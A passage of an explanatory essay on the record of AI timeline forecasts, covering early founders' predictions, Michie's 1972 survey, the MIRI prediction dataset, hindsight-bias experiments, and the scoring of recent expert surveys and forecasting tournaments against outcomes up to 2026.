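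The date a claim refers to can also change even when the wording stays the same. Anyone who copies ZME's "just a decade ago" in 2030 will be making a claim about 2020, when researchers had already given forecasts of around 2060 in more than one survey.

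## The opposite claim that AI was always promised within twenty years

No account from the time mentions Kurzweil's Stanford poll, but the early promises of human-level AI are in print, and several of the people who made them founded the field. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals for his review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The forecasts in the table all come from that review and are the best evidence for the claim that AI was always promised within about twenty years.

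| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | Machines will handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind | "A visible future" |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | By 1980 |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | None |
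| 1962 | Good | Machines that take over the hardest problems in science | 1978 |
| 1963 | John McCarthy, according to Hans Moravec | A fully intelligent machine in a decade | 1973 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the 1990s |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to Life magazine | A machine as intelligent as an average person in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 |
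| 1970 | Good | A machine far better than anyone at all intellectual work | 1984 to 2004 |

I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, comes closest to the caricature of an expert who always promises AI within twenty years. In 1962 he guessed that it would arrive in 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. His estimated wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Simon set no deadline for his broad claim of 1957. But in the same talk he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired, so he can hardly have been thinking of a remote future. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Critics most often quote his later statement that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". They usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which would move the deadline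 from 1985 to 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon listed work that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. The list is not a strong reason for doubt, because it is compatible with machines that can do all of that work. Simon was applying the theory of comparative advantage, which says that people keep the jobs in which they are least inferior, even if machines are better at everything. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast, a firm with few machines should use them for the accounts and let people dig. Simon did set a lower bar than the ESPAI, since his machines did not have to be cheaper than workers, but he forecast what machines would be able to do by a given date, and critics can fairly quote that.

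The Minsky quotation from Life is much weaker evidence. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Darrach's article also has plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and describing the Stanford robot Shakey as fit to explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, also complained of imaginary quotations. Darrach added that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable was wishful and commonly said they would need 15 years. That would support the twenty-year claim better than the Minsky quotation does if it came from a more careful reporter.

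Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no similar statement from McCarthy before 1977. McCarthy gave a range of five to five hundred years in 1972, but that doesn't show what either man thought in the 1960s. According to Moravec, when McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963, he aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec considered plausible for the time. Moravec wrote this 25 years later, but McCarthy himself recalled in 2006 that AI had turned out "harder than we thought". What Minsky published in 1961 and 1967 is enough to place him among the optimists, even without the Life article.

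The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop gives no date for human-level AI, though it also has a reputation for overconfidence. McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that ten people spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. They expected a significant advance on at least one. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine the proposal as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

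They classify the Dartmouth proposal as a plan. An online version, *AI prediction case study 1*, argues that the proposal's confidence was understandable. Computers could already do calculations that had taken highly skilled people, so nobody had a solid reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. There were also grounds for doubt, because the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected to build a mind with so little memory had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

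### Researchers who did not share the optimism

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades of work.

At a panel discussion in 1961, the optimists failed to persuade at least one well-placed listener, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. Pierce gave a lecture on what computers could not yet do. McCarthy replied that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false", and Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked.

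Shannon took part in the same discussion and placed himself only slightly closer to the optimists than Pierce. He thought that good pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, which might be very hard to invent. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and starting to take over was "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". Shannon was one of the four people who signed the Dartmouth proposal, but he was not promising human-level AI in twenty years, though he did not give a later date either.

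Muehlhauser found no pessimistic forecasts from AI scientists of the period other than those of Shannon and Pierce, and Pierce said he was no expert on computers. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write about the subject. The vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss when human-level AI might come, so their writers could have been doubtful, hopeful or uninterested. He also calls his investigation incomplete and unsystematic, and describes his findings as impressions he would like others to check. He did not have time for Margaret Boden's large history of the field, and he thinks he might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the question.

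### Michie's survey of 1972

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, carried out the earliest known survey on the question. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found from archives that Michie first tried the questionnaire on a small group on the first and last days of a conference by Lake Como in June 1972. He then gave it to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973).

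Michie asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents expected it within 20 years (by 1992), 32% in 20 to 50 years (by 2022), and 42% in more than 50 years. The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.

The middle respondent is in the second group, so people usually give the median as 50 years. That may be somewhat too long because, according to Grace (2015) in *Michie and overoptimism*, there seem to have been only five options, and someone who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If views in that group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. That is still about twice the supposed standard promise of 20 years, and Grace notes that most later surveys had medians of 30 to 40 years.

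Corrections to this claim can go too far. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that almost all participants expected to wait more than twenty years, which cannot be right if 27% chose twenty years or less.

The survey came late in the period of optimism. Researchers had spent some sixteen years since Dartmouth finding out how hard the work was, so their answers are a poor guide to what the field believed in 1960. Michie did not ask for probabilities, and he warned that he could offer only "samples of subjective opinion" because there was no objective basis for a forecast. But he questioned far more people than the handful whose early forecasts are famous, and nearly three-quarters of his respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. Less than two years earlier, Darrach had reported that AI researchers commonly said fifteen years.

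Muehlhauser found few experts who discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Senior researchers were already uneasy about it, and at a panel in 1984 they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues what might follow if they raised expectations too high. In the largest collection of individual forecasts, Muehlhauser counted only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. Both men worked out their dates from trends in computing power. Few people seem to have promised in print during those two decades that AI would arrive within twenty years.

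### What the collected predictions show

The best-known statistical evidence for the twenty-year claim comes from that collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

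Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the 50% year if the forecaster gave one and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For a group of experts, he used the median. If someone predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. For vague phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or an end date. Treating "within 100 years" as a range, for example, turns it into 50 years, although the speaker may have meant something much closer to 100.

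Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts, and 21 of these (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 33 they attributed to non-experts, 13 (39%) were in the same range. They also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

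Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in about twenty years, but nearly two-thirds of their predictions were for some other time. The preference for twenty years does not prove that they were careless, since a forecaster who learns little new from one year to the next can reasonably keep predicting the same wait.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. The comparison had treated the 62 predictions with that label as expert predictions and the other 33 as non-expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Brooks, Good, Moravec and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the journalist from Life, counted as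 an expert while Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field, with these results:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

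He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But the difference between the first two rows is large and matches the surveys. Ordinary AI researchers put human-level AI more than 75 years away almost as often as they put it 10 to 25 years away.

The collection also included the results of Michie's survey as if they were one person's prediction, and Grace found that it apparently included them again under other names. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out survey results, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. It also adds a few predictions, for a total of 65.

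Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those 65 forecasts came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts worked for an institute with ties to the futurist circle, and Muehlhauser suspects that people who spent their time among machine-learning researchers would have found quite different ones.

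The cleaned data support part of the twenty-year claim. All six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, which was the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. But these were public statements, and people with exciting forecasts have more reason to make them. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey medians were roughly a decade later, although the gap varied a lot and was almost zero for AGI researchers.

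Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suspected that recent ones shared their errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives a reason to doubt this inference. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 40. By 2012, all three of the 10-year predictions have failed, along with two of the 20-year ones and none of the 40-year ones. The failures average 14 years and the full set 23, even though each person always gave the same wait. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the rest. If they don't, later forecasters must have been giving different waits from earlier ones rather than repeating their mistake.

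### How one record supports both claims

People can argue that AI researchers always promise too much by quoting Simon, Good and the 27% of Michie's respondents who expected human-level AI by 1992, or that researchers used to think it was remote by quoting Shannon, Brooks and the 42% who expected it after 2022. They can use McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years for either argument by quoting only one end of it.

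Some of the most eminent people in the field did predict advanced AI within twenty years, and their forecasts failed. But "always" is wrong. The forecasts behind the claim came from people who spoke in public and had hopes for the technology, first a few founders up to about 1970 and later futurists and AGI researchers. The founders' forecasts don't show what their colleagues thought, since most of them left no forecast. In the two oldest polls of people in or around AI research, Michie's in 1972 and the one at AI@50 in 2006, large majorities predicted a wait of more than twenty years.

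The "centuries" claim relies on declared sceptics and on survey questions about every occupation. Many researchers have long thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away, and some gave much later dates. But the longest option in both Michie's survey and the AI@50 survey was "more than 50 years", which need not mean a century.

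## How hindsight distorts the lessons drawn

Anyone who quotes Simon or Brooks today knows how AI has turned out so far, which neither man knew when he spoke. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of the past. They usually find hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it seemed beforehand.

### The first experiments

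In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the experiments that started this research, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which of four possible outcomes had happened, and for three of these groups the sentence was false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome. The table shows the mean probabilities in one version, with 20 students in each group.

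| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which allowed 24 comparisons. In every one, the students who thought an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than the other students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect on the odds was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

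Some increase could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which students had to set the outcome aside. In one, he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending, and their probabilities for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In the other, they guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. The last task is closest to what people do when they say what experts used to believe.

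The second founding study, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their numbers.

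For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% two weeks after the forecast and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

These errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened. But they thought hardly any of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that someone who said 30% and remembers 50% doesn't learn that events they rate at 30% can catch them unprepared.

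Later research confirms hindsight bias but suggests it is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the average effect for real events is probably smaller.

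Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60. Both failures also tested for a link with symptoms of depression, so they may be two reports of the same study.

It is also unclear how much the bias affects scientists judging their own results. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results no more or less expected than the others did. Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who ran the study, concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. But they compared how expected the results felt to researchers, which tests the bias less directly than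 checking memories against written forecasts.

### Why the "centuries" story looks like the opposite error

Hindsight bias should make people remember experts as expecting advanced AI sooner than they did. The effect should be strong, because most experts once thought human-level AI by the 2020s was unlikely. But people who say experts expected it to take centuries are making the opposite error.

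One possible reason is that the outcome isn't settled. Machines still cannot do every task or occupation, which is what the experts were asked about, so people are looking back partway through a period of fast progress. The students in the experiments, by contrast, knew the outcome or thought they did.

Another possible reason is surprise. In *I could never have expected it to happen*, Mazursky and Ofir (1990) reported three experiments in which people who saw an unexpected outcome remembered their predictions as further from that outcome than they had been. Mark and Mellor, in *we don't expect it happened*, denied that this was a true reversal of hindsight bias, partly because the participants were rating the quality of a product. *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (Ofir and Mazursky, 1997) reported three more experiments, which found the usual bias after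 mild or moderate surprise and a reversal after strong surprise.

Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, found nearly the reverse. In the experiment, 133 students read about a tennis match or an ancient battle, estimated each side's chances and learned who had won. Some then read arguments that favoured the loser, which made the result more surprising. When the students tried to recall their estimates a week later, this group showed the largest ordinary hindsight bias. This may be because surprised people work harder to make sense of a result and then find it hard to imagine having expected anything else. The experiment may not contradict Ofir and Mazursky, though, since an invented tennis match is unlikely to greatly surprise anyone.

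Part of the disagreement may come from treating different judgments as one. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish between misremembering a forecast, believing the outcome was inevitable, and believing one could have foreseen it. These judgments can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than before, yet their memories of their own expectations shifted toward what had happened. The same person can therefore sincerely say that nobody could have foreseen an outcome and remember their own forecast as closer to it than it was.

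There is fairly good evidence that surprise can make an event seem less foreseeable in hindsight, but the evidence that it reverses people's memory of actual forecasts is weak and disputed. None of these experiments tested memories of what a whole profession had predicted decades earlier.

Surprise could still help explain the "centuries" story. According to *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias*, people may use their surprise at an outcome to judge how far off their prediction was. Someone who never knew the survey figures but was astonished by ChatGPT might likewise conclude that experts must have thought such things were a century off. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI forecasts.

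Even if such a reversal occurs, it would have to be very large for someone to remember the survey results as a forecast of a century. In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast for tasks reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Someone who remembered 2110, 87 years after the survey, as the 50% date would be off by 30 points, almost three times the average error in Fischhoff's first experiment and in the opposite direction. People could make that mistake much more easily by forgetting which question the experts answered or which expert gave the answer.

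### Choosing quotations once the outcome is known

An article can give a false picture of the past even when every quotation in it is accurate and correctly dated, if the writer chose them for how they look now.

The same 18 guesses that Martin Ford collected in 2018 could support opposite lessons, depending on when human-level AI appears. If it has not appeared by 2050, the four earliest guesses, from 2029 to 2040, will look wrong and the other 14 will not, so a writer looking for mistakes will find only optimists. If it appears in 2030, every guess except Kurzweil's will look too late, and Brooks's guess of 2200 will be the most newsworthy mistake.

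Until advanced AI arrives, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be proven wrong. When it arrives, all the forecasts of later dates will fail at once. Writers in a period of disappointment can therefore quote many failed predictions, while writers in a boom look for doubts that now seem foolish. This may be why the story that experts were too optimistic about AI and the story that they were too skeptical can both be popular.

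Someone looking back can easily find an expert who thought advanced AI was centuries away. In 2023, at least 15% of the researchers who gave a date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every occupation put it 200 years or more away. At that rate, a random group of ten of these researchers has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of including at least one who held that view, and a group of twenty has about a 96% chance.

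Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem important, as Fischhoff found when he asked students to rate each detail of the Gurkha war from one to seven. Students told that the British won gave an average of 5.8 to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those told that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. Similarly, a writer who has watched AI solve famous mathematics problems may find an old sceptical remark more telling than it seemed at the time.

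### Making other people's mistakes look larger

Some people benefit when past experts look more mistaken than they were. A forecast of 2029 was already unusual, 32 years earlier than the 2016 ESPAI's date for tasks, 2061. But it is 86 years earlier than an imagined consensus of 2115, which makes the forecaster look far more original. The same exaggeration can make a company's product or a newspaper's story seem more impressive.

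Roese and Vohs describe studies in which people who had some control over a bad outcome tended to say they could not have foreseen it, while people who were only watching more often claimed to have known. If the same is true of AI, researchers who regret where their work has led have a motive to say nobody expected it, and outside critics have a motive to say they themselves did. However, the findings on motives conflict, and this explanation is only one attempt to reconcile them.

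A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that anyone did. Kurzweil's account of the Stanford experts became less extreme in one respect as he retold it, and Hinton remembered being less sceptical than he had sounded in 2015. When a retelling differs from the written record, readers usually can't know whether the teller misremembered or embellished the story. Selective quotation is much easier to recognize, because the original exists and readers can compare it with the other answers given at the time.

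### The lessons people draw

The claim that experts were wrong by centuries greatly exaggerates the error in their recorded answers, yet people use it to dismiss cautious forecasts, such as a researcher's estimate of 2050. If machines could do every task by 2030, the 2016 survey's even-chance date of 2061 would be 31 years too late. The survey also gave a 10% chance by 2025, and a straight line between those two points gives about a 16% chance by 2030, so arrival by then would be a surprise but not a very unlikely one.

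The lesson would be doubtful even if the story were true. A huge past error would be a good reason to distrust experts' dates, including the early ones many now give. But no one could infer from it whether experts' current dates are too early or too late, because people who discover a large mistake can correct it too little or too much. If experts are unreliable, it is sensible to allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later.

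The opposite story, that researchers have promised human-level AI within twenty years ever since the 1950s, is used to dismiss the latest forecast. That forecast would indeed be uninformative if researchers really had said the same thing whatever the evidence. But an uninformative forecast can't support the further conclusion some people draw, that human-level AI must be far away. Someone who saw a 30% chance of it within twenty years before hearing the forecast should still see a 30% chance afterwards.

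The forecasts also changed. In 1972, 27% of Michie's respondents expected to wait 20 years or less. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, at least half of those asked for a number of years gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years. The questions differ, so the exact increase is uncertain, but HLMI is if anything the harder milestone. A reader therefore can't dismiss the recent forecasts as a repeat of the old ones.

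The guesses from Ford's group can support either story. Of the 18, four were for 22 years or less and seven were for a century or more. They ranged over 171 years, so no single result could prove them all right or all wrong. Someone who knows only the seven long guesses, however, would expect any early arrival of advanced AI to discredit the whole group.

### Checking a claim about what people used to think

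*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies where researchers tried to reduce it than in other studies.

More exact questions may reduce hindsight bias. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome first gave it a probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked how likely it had seemed before the event, the same people lowered their estimate to 49%, about what people usually say when they don't know the outcome.

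Roese and Vohs recommend imagining how things could have turned out differently, but stopping at two or three alternatives, because struggling to think of more can make the real outcome seem inevitable. If AI progress had stalled in 2022, for example, people would probably now be passing around the hopeful old quotations.

The original wording of a prediction is a safer guide than imagination because it shows what question the person answered, whether they gave a date, and what probability they attached to it. Even specialists in bias get references wrong. *Hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, whose joint paper was about Nixon's trips. A reader who noticed the mistake had seen the same reference elsewhere.

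The next step is to find the full set of answers. A quotation from a survey should come with the median and spread, and a quotation from a person should come with what that person's colleagues were saying at the time. If there are no other answers to compare it with, the quotation supports a claim about one person only.

Both the date when a person made a forecast and the date when somebody reported it need checking. A memory of 2015 written down in 2026 has had eleven years to change, so it is weaker evidence about 2015 than a statement printed that year. In the Nixon study, the share of people who misremembered in the expected direction rose after only a few months.

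Quotations also leave out the views of the five people who declined to give Ford an estimate, the 85% who did not answer the 2023 ESPAI, and the early researchers who never published a date. Their views could change any account of what "everyone" thought, but there may be no record of them.

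## How accurate past forecasts have been

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't yet be compared with what happened, so it is too early to use them to show that experts were badly wrong. In the ESPAI surveys from 2016 to 2023, the years by which experts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task are still decades away. Even when one of those years passes, the outcome will be weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because neither result can prove a 50% forecast wrong.

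AGI has no settled definition, so forecasters also need to agree on who decides whether it exists. For a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute chose Nick Bostrom as the judge and asked whether he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. In later surveys, the institute had its panelists decide by majority vote. Both rules produce a clear answer, but they require forecasters to predict people's opinions as well as the technology.

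Forecasts of smaller milestones, such as a machine folding laundry, are easier to score because there are many of them, their dates come sooner, and people can usually agree on whether a machine has done the task.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability each forecast gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of something that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, a 10% forecast of the same thing scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

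In early 2023, Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI in this way, using the fixed-probabilities answers about 32 narrow tasks. He left out the fixed-years answers because they covered periods of ten years or more, which had not yet ended. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, so he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with results published within six and a half years of it.

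He rounded each median forecast down to the highest probability whose date had passed, or up to 10% if none had. For example, respondents gave a 10% chance of AI writing simple Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he counted that forecast as 10%. The score can be calculated in four lines from his published medians and verdicts.

| Forecast after rounding | Milestones | Happened | Sum of squares |
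|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80, or 0.21 per milestone |

Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and giving random probabilities would have scored 0.33. He estimated that they had expected about nine of the milestones to be reached by then, and ten were.

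The score is less impressive beside another simple rule. Giving all 32 milestones the same 31% chance, the share that did happen, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for coming close to it, but their views on which tasks would come first hardly improved the score. Levermore judges those views more favorably because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones. However, he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

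He also tested whether the dates were too early or too late in general. Making every wait 1.5 times as long raised the score to 0.27, and making every wait 1.5 times shorter raised it to 0.29. (Recalculated from his published medians with the same rounding throughout, the figures are about 0.24 and 0.25, so the evidence that the researchers had the pace right is weaker than it looks.)

AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The six milestones that happened despite being given a 10% chance account for about seven-tenths of the total error. Four involved language or code: writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves in a game. The other two were transcribing speech and making a video from a photograph. Among the tasks given a 50% chance, machines had not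 yet folded laundry as well as people, won at StarCraft or Angry Birds, or mastered Atari games after twenty minutes of play.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 of the milestones had happened. After readers questioned his first version, he changed two verdicts, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

### Mathematics, decades early

The 2022 and 2023 rounds are harder to score fairly because most of their dates are still in the future. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that respondents in 2023 gave all but four of 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. Because a task with a ten-year forecast can arrive early at any time but can't be counted as late until 2033, anyone scoring these rounds today will mainly find forecasts that were too cautious. Laundry is a partial exception,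 since researchers in 2016 gave it an even chance by early 2022, and AI Impacts was still asking about it in both later rounds.

Fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) was probably one of the milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast. Grace and colleagues report a forecast of at least an even chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a large language model without help by 2028. By the end of 2025, an AI system had outscored human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research problems that includes fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2. RE-Bench isn't an exact test of the forecast, because it supplies working code to start from.

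Respondents put only four tasks more than ten years away: working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years), wiring a new house (17), proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals (22), and solving a long-standing open problem (27). The survey's example of an open problem was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

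AI Impacts asked about such a problem again in December 2024. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, who in October 2026 compared many forecasts with results. The 2023 answer had implied 2050, so if anything the researchers' forecast moved slightly later during a year of fast progress.

The first solution came 21 months later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an unreleased AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks with the company's model Claude. The Lean version of his proof is about 17 million lines long, and members of the Lean community checked it independently, according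 to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

One could say that in November AI only helped a mathematician with the proof. That is harder to argue for September, when thousands of AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had by then spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools. In a dispute over credit that hardly affects the forecast, Buckmaster asked whether their drafts had helped to train OpenAI's model. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release. It added that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models.

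People much closer to the subject than the average AI researcher were surprised too. OpenAI had tried its system on all six open Millennium problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." In October, after the Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Terence Tao still estimated that people and AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis together in about 2050. That same month, OpenAI released solutions to a large batch of other open problems, including a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered that problem "complete science fiction".

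A few people had expected something like this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, and might need a year or a year and a half. His timing was nearly right, though a rival solved one first. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a correct forecast in July 2025, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

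### The tournament and the panel

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant subjects took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the result AI later achieved.

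| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils, the experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The experts' date was about five years too late and the superforecasters' about ten.

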